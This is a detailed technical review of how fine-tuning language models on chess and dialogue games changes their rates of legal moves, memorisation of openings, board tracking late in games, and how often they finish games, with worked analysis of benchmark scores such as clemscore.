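ChessGPT-play, the tuned version of ChessGPT-base in *UniMaia*, seems to be specialised in openings. It was trained on Lichess games from 2013, each preceded by a written description. Its top choice matched the move played in 80.8% of positions on the test of named openings, but in only 39.8% and 43.4% of positions on two broader tests of predicting human moves.

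The starting model, ChessGPT-base, had almost the same profile, scoring 80.0% on the opening test and about 38% and 44% on the other two, according to results elsewhere in the paper. The prompts differed, so small gaps mean little, but tuning clearly did not create the contrast between openings and general play. The scores also don't measure legality, because the evaluation replaced every illegal move with a random legal one.

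In the larger UniMaia system, the language model encodes instructions for a specialised chess network whose weights stay fixed. The system averaged 66.6% over four opening tests with ChessGPT-base as the language model and 62.9% with ChessGPT-play, even though ChessGPT-play averaged 83.8% on its own. Scores on the two broader tests hardly changed. Training the model to predict opening moves made it slightly worse at the different task of encoding instructions for another network.

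Part of the drop came from the prompt format. When the experimenters added the separator that ChessGPT-play had seen during tuning, the average recovered to 65.0%. Random variation could account for some of the rest. On the main opening test, four runs of one unchanged configuration scored between 64.3% and 65.8%. ChessGPT-play scored 63.6% without the separator, just below that range, and 64.9% with it, so any loss is small.

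A longer training run shows a similar trade-off within openings. Between the December 2018 and December 2022 checkpoints of the full UniMaia system, accuracy rose from 80.4% to 81.6% when the prompt spelled out the whole opening line, but fell from 73.9% to 70.9% when the prompt contained only partial information. The December 2013 checkpoint scored 67.0% with partial information, so the later training undid part of an earlier gain.

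ChessGPT-play's training curves point to another effect. Its loss levelled off after about 50 steps, but the entropy of its predictions kept falling. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the options:

$$H = -\sum_m p(m) \log p(m)$$

Entropy is high when many options have similar probabilities and zero when one has all of the probability. The loss depends only on the probability of the move played, so entropy can fall while the loss stays the same. Suppose a model faces two positions with two candidate moves each, and gives every move 50%. Its average loss and average entropy are both 0.69. If it later gives the correct move 80% in one position and 31.25% in the other, it has become more confident in both positions but favours the wrong move in the second. Its average loss is still 0.69, but its average entropy has dropped to 0.56.

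*UniMaia* interprets the curves the same way, as rising confidence without a matching rise in accuracy. If this also happens off-book, the model would assign more probability to a misplaced stock reply, so a second or third attempt would more often produce the same move. The experiment did not measure this.

### Tests that separate recall from skill

The most direct check for memorisation is to compare the model with a lookup table, which finds each test position in the training games and plays the most frequent continuation. If the position is absent, the table gives no move. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 positions, the table might contain 400. A model that finds the best move in 92% of those 400 and 35% of the other 600 scores 58% overall, but only the 35% is clear evidence that it does more than recall exact positions.

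None of the studies here compared a model with such a table, although removing duplicates from KinGPT's test set partly served the same purpose. For models trained on games, *Generalization or Memorization?* notes that some overlap is unavoidable because games share openings. When the training data is secret, researchers can use a public database instead, as in the GPT study.

A simpler method is to leave the first moves out of the score. *UniMaia* omitted the first five moves by each side in a set of over-the-board games. ChessGPT-base's accuracy fell from 47.9% to 43.4%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct's rose from 55.1% to 55.7%. Many games are still in known theory after five moves, so the remaining score may still include memorised moves.

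To test how a model plays once opening theory stops, a tester can take a known line, replace one of the opponent's moves with a random legal move, and check whether the model's reply is legal and how good it is. Increasing the number of random moves from one to ten would show whether reliability falls gradually or suddenly. But random moves are often blunders, so the positions they create are strange as well as new. Choosing a sound but rare move keeps the difficulty closer to that of a normal game.

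Chess960 removes opening theory by shuffling the pieces behind the pawns into one of 960 starting positions. Apart from castling, the rules of movement stay the same. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, used it to test a network with 270 million parameters. They had trained the network from scratch on more than 500 million positions, written as FEN strings and labelled with Stockfish's best move. The system did not block illegal moves.

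The network's first move was legal in 96.45% of the unfamiliar Chess960 starting positions. Over whole games, 99.36% of its moves were legal, compared with 99.92% in standard chess, so its rate of illegal moves was eight times as high in Chess960. If errors were independent, the network would play 40 moves without an illegal one in 77% of Chess960 games and 97% of standard games.

Against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the model placed third of six in standard chess and fifth in Chess960. On Lichess, where it played people and other programs, its rating was about the same in both games (1550 and 1571). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that this is because human players also rely on memorised openings and lose them in Chess960, while Stockfish searches for moves the same way in both games. The two Lichess ratings also come from different groups of players, so similar ratings need not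 mean equal strength. The Stockfish results are therefore better evidence that the model played worse in Chess960, but they do not test its openings, because full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides of each Chess960 game.

In a more extreme test, White had up to 15 knights and four rooks against a lone king. The network's moves were legal in 90.2% of these positions but matched Stockfish's first choice in only 2%. Knowledge of the rules carried over to unfamiliar positions much better than knowledge of good moves. GPT-4o made legal moves in only about 48% of random-placement positions without check. The two sets of positions differ, but the contrast suggests that a network can follow the rules more reliably than GPT-4o did in unfamiliar positions.

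However, this network learned chess from random initial weights and is not a fine-tuned language model. It also saw only the current position, so it could not match earlier moves against memorised games. Neither the KinGPT nor the UniMaia paper reports a Chess960 test. Testing a general language model before and after chess tuning, with the same Chess960 positions and prompt, would show whether tuning helps it produce more legal moves only in familiar openings or also where memorised theory cannot help.

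## Illegal moves late in the game

Once a chess game leaves known opening theory, a model has to work out where the pieces are. This could get harder as the game goes on, at least for a model that reads a list of moves. In measurements, some models had more difficulty later in the game and others did not. Fine-tuning has usually made illegal moves much rarer than in the starting model, but there is no direct evidence about endgames.

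### Losing track of a piece

A model that reads only a move list has to reconstruct the board from it before every move. After 40 moves by each side, that means applying 80 changes in the right order, including captures that remove a piece without naming it. Take this line of the Ruy López:

`1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5 a6 4. Bxc6 dxc6 5. O-O f6 6. d4 exd4 7. Nxd4 c5 8. Nb3 Qxd1 9. Rxd1 Bg4 10. f3 Be6`

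On move 4, White's bishop takes a knight on c6 and a black pawn takes the bishop. The move list records the second capture only as dxc6, which gives the pawn and the square but not the captured piece. Suppose the model updates the pawn's position but keeps the bishop on c6. The error causes no illegal move for the next six moves, because White's actual moves are legal with or without that bishop. On move 7 the black pawn advances to c5, so no other piece is on c6 to conflict with the bishop. On move 11 the model plays Bd5, moving the bishop from c6 to d5, which is illegal because the bishop was captured on move 4.

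White does still have a bishop on c1, and 11. Bf4 would be legal. But that bishop can only reach dark squares, and d5 is light. To rule out Bd5, the model has to know which bishop is left, and the letter B does not distinguish them. The FEN string for the same position contains a single capital B, in the group that describes White's first rank:

`r3kbnr/1pp3pp/p3bp2/2p5/4P3/1N3P2/PPP3PP/RNBR2K1 w kq - 1 11`

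One tracking error can spoil many later moves, so the legal-move rate may fall during a game, whereas $p^n$ assumes that it stays constant. Suppose a model makes a lasting tracking error with probability $q$ each time either side moves, and plays an illegal move with probability $b$ whenever its picture of the board is wrong. After $t$ moves, counting both sides, its chance of an illegal move is

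$$b\left(1-(1-q)^t\right)$$

With invented values of 0.2% for $q$ and 20% for $b$, the chance is 0.8% after ten moves by each side and 3.0% after 40.

In a standard language model, the internal values calculated for an early move do not change when later moves arrive, so a mistake in them can affect every later calculation. But the model also has access to the moves themselves at each turn, and may get right what it previously got wrong. An error is harder to correct when a reasoning model writes down a wrong board, because that board becomes part of the text it continues from.

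A model can track the board from a move list. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning* (2024) describes a small model that was trained on 16 million Lichess games in PGN and predicts a legal move in 99.8% of cases. A linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, can extract the board state from it. However, the 99.8% is an average over whole games, so the rate could be lower near the end.

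### Rare endgames and kings in check

Training data contains fewer late positions than early ones because many games end before an endgame. Late positions also repeat much less, since endgames differ widely in which pieces remain and where. This should matter most for a model that learned which moves are legal partly from familiar arrangements of pieces. But a nearly empty board has fewer blocked lines and pins, so the rules may be easier to apply.

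Check is a clearer source of illegal moves. A player in check has to move the king, capture the attacker or block the line of attack, and in double check the king must move. Suppose a player in check has 30 moves that would be legal without the check, and three of them get out of it. A model that overlooked the check and picked one of the 30 at random would play a legal move 10% of the time. In the random-placement positions that Pleiss and colleagues tested, rates of illegal moves in check ranged from 21.9% for GPT-5 with moderate reasoning to 99.3% for GPT-3.5. Without check, they ranged from 0.9% to 87.8%.

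A long game is also likely to contain a check. Of the training games used in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), only 9.1% had no check, and games with a check were on average about 1.6 times as long as games without one. Some of that difference arises because a longer game offers more chances to give check.

The same study trained a model of 9.7 million parameters only on games without a check, then tested it on replies to the first check in other games. The model ranked a legal reply above an illegal one in 77.2% of comparisons, against 56.1% for a ranking by how often players make each move. So it had learned part of the rule from games where the rule never applied directly, presumably because players in those games also avoided exposing their own king.

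### Move lists and board strings

A board string gives the current position, so the model does not need to replay the game, and earlier tracking errors do not carry over. The string also stays about the same length as the game goes on, while a move list grows. However, the model has to decode the string by counting empty squares and working out which lines are open.

*ChessArena* compared the two inputs on the same 1,000 positions. In one condition, the model received a FEN string and up to ten recent moves. In the other, called blindfold, it received the whole game as a conversation and no board. The table shows how often each model's move was legal when it wasn't given a list of legal moves. The first four models reason at length before answering.

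| | Board string | Move list |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.0% | 86.9% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | 90.7% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5% | 68.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.5% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.6% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.2% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.7% | 66.0% |

All four reasoning models did worse with the move list, and their failures came in longer games. DeepSeek-R1's legal moves came after 72 conversation turns on average and its illegal ones after 112. For o3, the averages were 88 and 129. When the experimenters asked two of the models to write out the board for 100 positions, DeepSeek-R1 got five right and Doubao got one. Doubao sometimes kept repeating the same moves while replaying a game. Answers had a length limit, so some failures may be unfinished answers rather than wrong moves.

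The other four models did slightly better with the move list, and game length made little difference to them. GPT-4.1's legal and illegal moves both came after an average of 94 turns. *ChessArena* found that several of these models, including GPT-4.1, mostly continued from the last move in the conversation, for example by moving the same piece again. That piece is still on the board unless the opponent has just captured it, so this is an easy way to find a legal move. The four models' better results therefore don't mean that they tracked the board better.

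Giving a model both inputs can also help. GPT-4.1 chose a legal move 68.4% of the time when the prompt contained only the board string, and 75.4% when it also included the game's moves in PGN. Its share of top moves rose from 28.4% to 34.5%.

In *ChessArena*'s full games, illegal moves became less common as play went on, contrary to the idea that legality declines with length. Across all models, 5.4% of attempted moves were illegal in the first 40 moves, 3.2% between moves 40 and 80, and 1.9% between moves 80 and 120. Illegal moves also became rarer as pieces left the board. *ChessArena* attributes this to endgames being simpler.

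Another explanation is that the weakest models rarely reached an endgame. Seed-Coder-8B-Instruct, for instance, lost 28 of its 30 games by forfeit, and its losses came at move 4 on average. It therefore added many illegal moves to the early figures and almost none to the late ones. The totals also include many games in which the models received a list of legal moves. To separate the two explanations, a tester would have to give a single model positions from every phase, whether or not it would reach them in its own games.

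### The check symbol

Chess notation marks a check with a plus sign, as in Nd4+. The mark is redundant because the board already shows whether the king is under attack, but a model can use it instead of the board. Kutasov and Steinberg studied this in *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT*, using an 8-layer model by Adam Karvonen that is also called ChessGPT but is unrelated to ChessGPT-base. With a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into separate features, they examined 30 features that signalled whether the player to move was in check.

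When the researchers deleted the plus sign after a checking move, the features almost never activated, and the probability of a legal reply fell from about 100% to 60%. They described the project as five days of hacking that might contain bugs.

A later bootcamp project repeated the test and tried to fix the problem. As Yusuf, in *Checking out models*, reports, the team removed the plus signs from 10,000 games and fine-tuned the model on them. The legal-move rates in check positions were:

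| | With the plus sign | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 99.3% | 57.6% |
| After retraining | 97.9% | 92.2% |

Retraining removed most of the dependence on the symbol. It made the model much more reliable in the other notation but slightly less reliable in the original, where the share of illegal moves rose from 0.7% to 2.1%. The write-up gives no margin of error.

Yusuf concludes that the original model could not detect check without the symbol, and that retraining forced it to compute checks from the positions of the pieces. But Kutasov and Steinberg had found that the original model correctly predicted the plus sign about 97% of the time, so it must already have been able to detect most checks. In its training data, a move without a plus sign never gave check, so deleting the symbol falsely indicated that the king was safe. Retraining may mainly have taught the model to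 ignore that false signal, which would explain why 10,000 games were enough after original training on 16 million.

Two other retraining runs sharply lowered the model's legal-move rate. The rate was originally 99.1% with the capture symbol x in the notation and 89.6% without it. After fine-tuning on 10,000 games without the symbol, the rates were about 49% and 45%. Fine-tuning on games with randomly inserted plus signs lowered the rate to about 50%. Both drops came from training on altered notation, and Yusuf notes that the set-up may have been unsuitable for the capture experiment. The team did not measure whether the moves became better, so the runs do not show that the model gained skill while making more illegal moves.

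### Tuning gpt-3.5-turbo under several prompts

An informal experiment from the winter of 2023–24 shows that the layout of a move list can matter even after tuning. The experimenters tested gpt-3.5-turbo, then OpenAI's standard chat model. Some prompts gave the game so far in one block of standard algebraic notation, while others split the same game into a conversation in which the user and the model took turns to move. The test positions came from random points in recorded games, no earlier than the third turn.

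Before tuning, the best prompts produced illegal moves about 5% of the time and the worst a little over 25%, excluding prompts that often failed to produce any move. Small changes in wording had large effects. Ending the prompt with a reminder of the task helped a lot, while adding three sample moves, one of them miswritten, made results worse.

The experimenters then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each prompt using best-of-N tuning, in which the model proposes several answers, a scoring program picks the best, and the model is trained to imitate it. Most of the differences between the single-block prompts disappeared, but two clusters remained, because the copies tuned on conversations still played illegal moves more often than those tuned on single blocks. The two layouts contain the same moves, and reading one instead of the other requires little more than skipping some line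 breaks.

All the tuned copies played illegal moves more often than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model that continues text instead of chatting, which did so about 0.25% of the time as Black and 0.1% as White. Yet with the best prompts, the chat model's average move quality was not clearly different from that of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

The experimenters suspected that either the chat format or OpenAI's chat training was hurting the model's performance. If the training was responsible, that would be a loss in the strict sense. But they could not test the model as it was before chat training, and comparing it with related models cannot show whether the training was responsible.

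They also concluded that results from tuning with one prompt are a poor guide to how well a model could perform with another. Commenters thought this went too far. One suspected that OpenAI's tuning service used a very small low-rank adapter, which might be too weak to change the model's behaviour, and suggested tuning all the weights instead. The same commenter thought the experimenters might have used too little data. Another pointed out that small changes in a tuning set-up, even in the random seed, can greatly affect the result. The two clusters are therefore a finding about one model under one tuning service, and may not be a permanent limit even there. The experimenters did not break down illegal moves by move number.

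### ChessLLM and complete games

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Complete Chess Games Enable LLM Become A Chess Master*, gave their model, ChessLLM, a board string instead of the move history. They argue that the best move depends on the current position, so a growing history wastes space.

The 99.11% legal-move rate mentioned earlier comes from 10,000 test positions, half of them from rounds 20 to 40 of a game. The positions were not in the training data but came from the same distribution. For games against Stockfish, Zhang and colleagues report only that first attempts were legal more than 90% of the time. If the rate were exactly 90% and errors were independent, about 98% of 40-move games would include an illegal attempt. Part of the gap between the test and game rates may be due to sampling, which was set to produce varied moves in the games. The game rate is still more relevant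 to finishing a game.

The training data combined short games from a public database with long games from endgames that Stockfish played against itself. A model trained on both rated 350 Elo points higher than one trained only on the short games. The long games also raised the share of legal first attempts, although the rate fluctuated. This supports the idea that a shortage of endgames in the training data is part of the problem. But adding the long games increased the amount of data, so the endgame positions may not account for the whole gain.

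ChessLLM got its published rating of 1788 with up to ten attempts allowed per move, which hides nearly all illegal first attempts. The rating comes from a match against Stockfish at skill level 2, which Zhang and colleagues rate between 1570 and 1720. ChessLLM won 30 games, drew one and lost 69, so its rating should not be higher than Stockfish's.

The usual way to estimate strength from a match is the performance rating:

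$$R = R_{\text{opponent}} + 400 \log_{10} \frac{s}{1-s}$$

where $s$ is the share of points scored. With a score of 30.5% and 1645 as the midpoint of the opponent's range, this gives about 1502. The matches against levels 0 and 1 give about 1510 and 1572, and the average of the three is 1528. This agrees with *Generalization or Memorization?*, whose author, Ethan Tang, recalculated the rating as 1530. Tang traces the discrepancy to the original method, which updated the rating after each game by an undisclosed amount. A rating calculated that way depends on its starting value as well as on the results.

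None of this suggests that tuning made the model less likely to play legal moves. Tang also tested OpenLLaMA-3B, the model before tuning, on checkmate puzzles, and only 5.5% of its first attempts were legal. The tests differ, but not by enough to explain so large a gap between the two models.

### Qwen3-8B with and without the legal moves

*ChessArena* gives the clearest figures for one model before and after tuning. Its developers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on chess discussions and selected games from the test bed, then applied GRPO with rewards based on Stockfish. They tested each stage on the same 1,000 positions, given as board strings, with and without a list of legal moves. "Top moves" are Stockfish's three highest-ranked moves.

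| | Legal, with list | Top moves, with list | Legal, without list | Top moves, without list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 96.2% | 13.4% | 9.8% | 2.1% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 96.9% | 23.4% | 66.3% | 13.3% |
| After GRPO | 92.9% | 40.2% | 87.6% | 20.2% |

Without the list, tuning made the model much more reliable. It became about nine times as likely to play a legal move, though one move in eight was still illegal.

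With the list, the share of top moves tripled, but the legal-move rate fell by 3.3 percentage points. The model became better on average but less reliable than its starting model, which is a loss by the definition used earlier. The drop came during reinforcement learning, after supervised fine-tuning had slightly raised the legal-move rate.

The loss did not appear in the full games. With the list, illegal or unreadable moves made up 2.9% of the starting model's attempts and 0.4% of the tuned model's. A second model, Seed-Coder-8B, improved on the 1,000 positions, from 59.3% to 99.5% legal moves with the list and from 4.5% to 85.1% without it. The loss occurred on one test of one model and does not seem to be a general effect of this kind of training.

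In games, the tuned Qwen3-8B depended heavily on the list. With it, the model reached a rating of 1776 and lost none of its 16 games. Without it, the model's rating was 1472, and 30.7% of its attempted moves were illegal. It lost nine of 16 games, all by forfeit at move 6 on average, long before the endgame. It won the other seven because its opponents forfeited.

The paper suggests that the tuned model may still rely on memorisation instead of strategic understanding. However, on a separate test that it was not trained for, the tuned model identified the piece on a given square 79% of the time, compared with 36% before tuning. When asked for all the legal moves of a piece, it gave lists in which about 53% of the moves were correct, up from 14%. The model seems to have learned to read the board much better, but not well enough to play without being given the legal moves. *ChessArena* found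 that only models scoring above 90% on the legal-move test, for both the correctness and the completeness of their lists, could do so effectively.

### More data, fewer illegal moves

The strongest evidence against any general trade-off comes from experiments that vary the amount of tuning. In *Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data*, Fauber (2024) fine-tuned two small language models (28 million and 125 million parameters) on between 1,000 and 1,000,000 examples. Each prompt listed the pieces and their squares, so the models could predict White's next move without replaying the game.

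Before tuning, these two models and eight others, with up to 8 billion parameters, produced no legal moves in 1,000 positions. After tuning on a million examples, the larger of the two nearly always produced a legal move. With little data, it often gave check with a piece that was not on the board, but this became much rarer as the data grew. This is the same kind of error as the phantom bishop, but here the model received the position directly, so the cause cannot be a mistake in replaying the moves.

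Repetition probably explains part of the near-perfect result. The dataset held 10 million positions with White's reply, but only about 80,000 of these pairs were distinct. Fauber acknowledges that common early positions appear in both the training and the test data. A harder test used problems in which White can give check or checkmate in one move. When trained on a million examples without a sentence stating the goal of the game, the larger model made legal moves in 60% of these problems, up from 16% with 1,000 examples. Adding the sentence made essentially no difference. Only 12% of the model's moves were legal and also gave check or checkmate.

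The models therefore performed unevenly across ordinary game positions and problems, but training on more data increased the share of legal moves on both. Fauber concludes that the models learned the aim of the game before its rules, because they often gave check with illegal moves. More training reduced this lag. Repeating the same 100,000 examples helped only for the first five to ten passes.

### What happens to endgame legality

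None of these studies reports legal-move rates by move number or game phase for the same model before and after fine-tuning, so there is no direct evidence that fine-tuning has ever lowered a model's rate of legal moves in the endgame. Such a drop could have gone unnoticed because every average here combines the phases. The large overall gains make it unlikely for models that began with hardly any legal moves, but it is more plausible for models that already played legally most of the time.

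*Generalization or Memorization?* reports another loss of legality, in a model that had already learned chess. ChessGPT-Chat, a version of ChessGPT-base tuned further for conversation, had a legal-move rate of 76.3% on checkmate puzzles, compared with 83.7% for ChessGPT-base. It also found the best move less often, at 21.3% compared with 27.9%, so this is not an example of skill rising while legality falls. The puzzles are also not sorted by game phase.

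### Winning by prolonging the game

If a model becomes less reliable as the move list grows, an opponent can win by prolonging the game. The developer of a 2.7-billion-parameter model, trained from scratch on PGN games, described this weakness. The model beat the developer and a colleague rated about 1800, but it started to make mistakes in very long games. The developer's team suspected that it had trouble reconstructing the board from a long list of moves. This evidence is anecdotal and doesn't include a count of illegal moves, and the model had not been fine-tuned.

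Even if a language model's error rate stays constant, a longer game gives it more chances to make an illegal move. In *ChessArena*, a program that chose random legal moves won 91 of its 284 games, 87 of them because the language model forfeited by making illegal moves or giving answers in the wrong format. The program's wins came at move 44 on average. A model that makes frequent errors can lose this way even in a short game. According to *Causal Masking on Spatial Data*, an earlier chess model based on GPT-2 lost every game against the weakest level of Stockfish through repeated illegal moves.

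An opponent trying to cause illegal moves could cause more of them than the random player did. Giving check leaves the model with few legal replies. Against Karvonen's model, an opponent who gave check and left out the plus sign that marks it could expect an illegal reply about 40% of the time. An opponent could also shuffle pieces back and forth to lengthen the move list without changing much on the board, although draws by repetition and the fifty-move rule limit how long this can go on.

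The tactic works only if the model loses the game for making illegal moves. Blocking those moves in software or allowing many retries removes most of the benefit. Giving the model a string that describes the current board should also weaken the tactic, because the input no longer grows with the game. The opponent still has to avoid checkmate until the model makes an illegal move, which is harder if tuning has improved the model's opening and middlegame.

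## Games and tasks the model no longer finishes

Fine-tuning on games usually helps a language model finish more of them, at least when the test games resemble the training games. Results on unfamiliar games are mixed. Some models finish fewer games than they did before tuning, and a score that combines finishing with playing well can hide the drop.

### How a task ends early

Much of the evidence comes from dialogue games, which a model plays by exchanging messages with a program or another model. In Taboo, for example, one player describes a word without using certain related words, and the other tries to guess it. A program called the game master passes messages between the players, checks each reply and can abort the game if a reply breaks the rules.

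Games other than chess also have forbidden actions. *Acquire, Repair, Preserve* (Li, 2026) gives an example from Wordle, where the player has to find a five-letter word. The target was "grind". After two guesses, a tuned model correctly worked out which letters were in the right place, but then guessed "ringer", which has six letters, and the game master aborted the game. The model had learned by imitating successful games, which rarely show what to avoid. Tuning could also cause forbidden actions by teaching a habit that is legal in the training games but not in a new one.

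A reply may contain a good action in a format that the program can't read. In one navigation game, the whole reply has to be something like "GO: north". *First Make It Playable, Then Make It Good* (Huq and Madhyastha, 2026) lists typical faults, such as an added explanation, a missing "GO:", wrong capitals or several moves at once. Tuning can cause these by making a different format more probable than the required one. Fixing one fault can also cause another. After Li trained a model not to repeat guesses or get their length wrong, it began to invent words and to write the answer line twice.

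A model can end a task too early by sending a stop signal when it could have continued. In the navigation game, the reply "DONE" declares the task complete and ends the game. Every reply also ends with a hidden marker, and tuning on very short answers might make the model more likely to produce that marker too early. A model can also fail to stop when it should. Huq and Madhyastha cut their training games at 1,024 tokens, which left about 82% of them complete, so the training data lacked the endings of the longest games. They also had to change the finished model's settings to make it stop at the marker that ends a chat reply. With the wrong settings, a model can write past the end of its turn even if training did no damage.

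A looping model repeats an action that makes no progress, and the effect on its score depends on the game's rules. In Wordle, a repeated guess doesn't abort the game, so the model uses up its guesses and the game counts as finished but lost. In *LLM CHESS*, a model that goes ten conversation turns without making a move forfeits the game. Tuning can concentrate probability on fewer replies, as it did in ChessGPT-play, whose predictions fell in entropy. This might encourage loops, but none of these studies tests that.

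An output can reach a length limit before the model has given its answer. Training that rewards long reasoning could make this more common, and so could a loop within a single reply. Time limits have a similar effect. *LLM CHESS* reports that OpenAI's models timed out more often at higher reasoning settings. It excludes those games from the results against a random opponent but includes them in the results against a chess engine.

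### How clembench scores a game

Clembench is a collection of dialogue games with automatic scoring. For each game, "played" is the percentage of episodes (single playthroughs) that the game master did not abort, and "quality" is the average task score over those episodes. A game that the model plays properly and loses still counts as played. The clemscore averages each figure over the games and multiplies the results:

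$$\text{clemscore} = \frac{\bar{P}}{100} \times \bar{Q}$$

Here $\bar{P}$ is the average of played over all games. $\bar{Q}$ is the average of quality over only the games with at least one played episode, because quality is undefined for the others.

Suppose a model plays every episode of two games and scores 80 for quality in one and 20 in the other (invented numbers). Its average quality and its clemscore are both 50. If tuning then makes all its replies in the weaker game unreadable, the share of episodes played falls to 50%. That game also drops out of the quality average, which rises to 80. The clemscore falls to 40, but anyone looking only at quality would see a 30-point improvement.

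Each game also has the same weight in the quality average, however few episodes the model played. In one Wordle variant, Li's tuned model played only 3.33% of the episodes, but its score of 100 on them counted as much as its score on a game where it played every episode.

### Training Llama on seven games

In *Playpen*, Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues (2025) turned clembench into a training environment and compared three ways of tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. They trained it on seven games and held back eight others. Tests on the training games used new instances, such as new target words.

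For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitated successful games by various models. Two versions of DPO then started from the SFT model. The dialogue version compared a whole successful game with a failed one from the same starting point, while the turn version compared single replies to the same history. For GRPO, the model played each instance eight times, and the game's own quality score was the reward.

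| | Training games: played | Quality | Clemscore | Other games: played | Quality | Clemscore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.50 | 33.15 | 19.39 | 54.53 | 45.08 | 24.58 |
| SFT | 70.48 | 56.91 | 40.11 | 50.55 | 44.58 | 22.53 |
| SFT, then DPO (dialogue) | 63.54 | 50.89 | 32.33 | 51.67 | 37.74 | 19.50 |
| SFT, then DPO (turn) | 71.90 | 46.29 | 33.29 | 48.26 | 43.43 | 20.96 |
| GRPO | 57.55 | 43.25 | 24.89 | 67.38 | 50.34 | 33.92 |
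| SFT, then GRPO | 63.22 | 38.44 | 24.30 | 67.26 | 47.29 | 31.81 |

SFT made the model finish more of the training games and play them much better. In the other games, it finished four percentage points fewer than the starting model, and the quality of its play was almost the same. Horst and colleagues suggest that a model that only imitates transcripts may overfit to the rules and formats of particular games.

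GRPO alone had nearly the opposite effect. In the training games, played fell from 58.50% to 57.55% while the clemscore rose by 5.5 points. A drop of less than one point, with no margin of error, is weak evidence that GRPO raises the average while reducing the number of finished games. In games the model had not trained on, played rose by almost 13 points, so GRPO did not make the model less able to follow rules in general.

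Horst and colleagues note that GRPO after SFT avoids the drop, since the resulting model played 63.22% of games, compared with 58.50% for the original model. But this round of GRPO started from the SFT model, which played 70.48%. Compared with the SFT model, GRPO reduced both the percentage of games played and the quality of play in the training games, and raised both in the others. Whether this counts as a loss in the training games therefore depends on whether the baseline is the original model or the SFT model.

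The pattern is much clearer in a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B. After SFT and dialogue-level DPO, it finished fewer episodes in both the training games and the other games, but scored higher on those it finished. In the training games, the share of episodes played fell from 64.57% to 52.44%, while quality rose from 57.67 to 70.41. These changes almost cancelled out, and the clemscore fell only from 37.24 to 36.92. In the other games, the share played fell from 82.29% to 73.66%, while quality rose from 57.57 to 61.71. Some of the gain in quality may be the selection effect described earlier, because the quality scores before and after tuning are not based on the same finished episodes.

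SFT alone did not have this effect on the larger model. It raised the share of games the model finished to 81.57% for the training games and 85.57% for the others, so the loss came with the DPO stage. The experiment did not include GRPO at this size because of its cost.

### Li's results on unseen games

The LM Playschool Challenge invited teams to improve a model of their choice through conversational interaction. The organisers tested the entries on hidden games and measured each entry's improvement over its base model. Li entered a tuned version of Alibaba's two-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-2B. Li first trained the base model on successful episodes of 16 games, then used preference pairs to correct particular Wordle errors, and finally scaled down the whole update.

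In the official results, each pair of figures gives the starting model first and the tuned model second:

| | Played | Quality | Clemscore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public games | 27.22 → 78.63 | 39.20 → 49.50 | 10.67 → 38.92 |
| Hidden tests, familiar games | 47.32 → 82.62 | 28.33 → 49.83 | 13.41 → 41.17 |
| Hidden tests, unseen game families | 35.19 → 33.08 | 10.56 → 23.81 | 3.72 → 7.88 |

In familiar games, tuning improved both parts of the score. The starting model could not play several of these games at all, including a text adventure that the tuned model finished every time. The hidden tests of familiar games also include five ordinary question sets, where nearly every answer counts as played. Without these sets, the share played rose more steeply, from 31% to 78%, and did not fall in any of the 16 game configurations.

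In the unseen families, the score doubled while the share of played episodes fell slightly. Li concludes that higher quality on the episodes still in play accounts for the whole gain. That is true of the averages, but the results for individual games complicate it. The test has 13 configurations from eight game families, and three of them are variants of Wordle, the game that Li had trained on most heavily. Applying the clemscore formula separately to the two groups gives:

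| | Played | Quality | Clemscore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Wordle variants | 5.6 → 51.1 | 16.7 → 65.0 | 0.9 → 33.2 |
| Ten other configurations | 44.1 → 27.7 | 8.3 → 11.4 | 3.6 → 3.2 |

In the Wordle variants, the tuned model finished far more games and also played them better. Li calculates that these variants account for 82.5% of the total improvement among configurations that improved. In the other games, the model became much less likely to finish, and its clemscore fell slightly. The overall share of games finished ("played") dropped only a little because the gain in Wordle offset most of this loss.

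The share of episodes the model finished fell sharply in some games: from 100% to 3.33% in Chronicle, from 80% to 25% in Blackjack, and from 83% to 33% in a version of Clean Up. Frozen Lake is the best example of a higher score with fewer finished games. The model finished 40% of its episodes instead of 50%, but quality rose from 26 to 56.

In Chronicle, the share of episodes the model finished fell from 100% to 3% after fine-tuning. This had little effect on its clemscore because the starting model's average quality was only 5 out of 100. A model that usually plays badly can stop finishing its games and lose almost no clemscore. The drop would matter much more to a user who needs a valid answer every time.

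Li does not report what went wrong in the aborted episodes of the unseen games. The model may have used a format from its training games, chosen forbidden actions or failed in some other way.

### How much weight a two-point drop can bear

The hidden test of unseen families contained 360 episodes. If played were simply the share of those episodes that reached an end, the drop from 35.19% to 33.08% would amount to about eight episodes. Treating every episode as an independent coin toss gives the difference a standard error of

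$$\sqrt{\frac{0.352 \times 0.648}{360} + \frac{0.331 \times 0.669}{360}} \approx 3.5\%$$

A drop of 2.1 points is well within that margin. Because the two models faced the same tasks, comparing their episodes in pairs could be more precise, but it would require the result of every episode.

The calculation is also too generous, because played is an unweighted average over the 13 configurations. Six of them fell, six rose and one stayed the same, with changes ranging from a drop of 97 points to a rise of 77. If the configurations are a sample of the unfamiliar games that a user might choose, the standard error of the average change is about 13 points, so a different selection of games could easily have turned the two-point drop into a rise of ten. The true error is probably larger, because this estimate treats the configurations as independent and the three Wordle variants are closely related.

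Random variation between repeated runs is a smaller problem. The evaluation used the most probable token at every step, and Li found that three tests of the same weights on a public development set gave clemscores between 43.35 and 44.09. The transcripts matched exactly in 13 of the set's 14 games.

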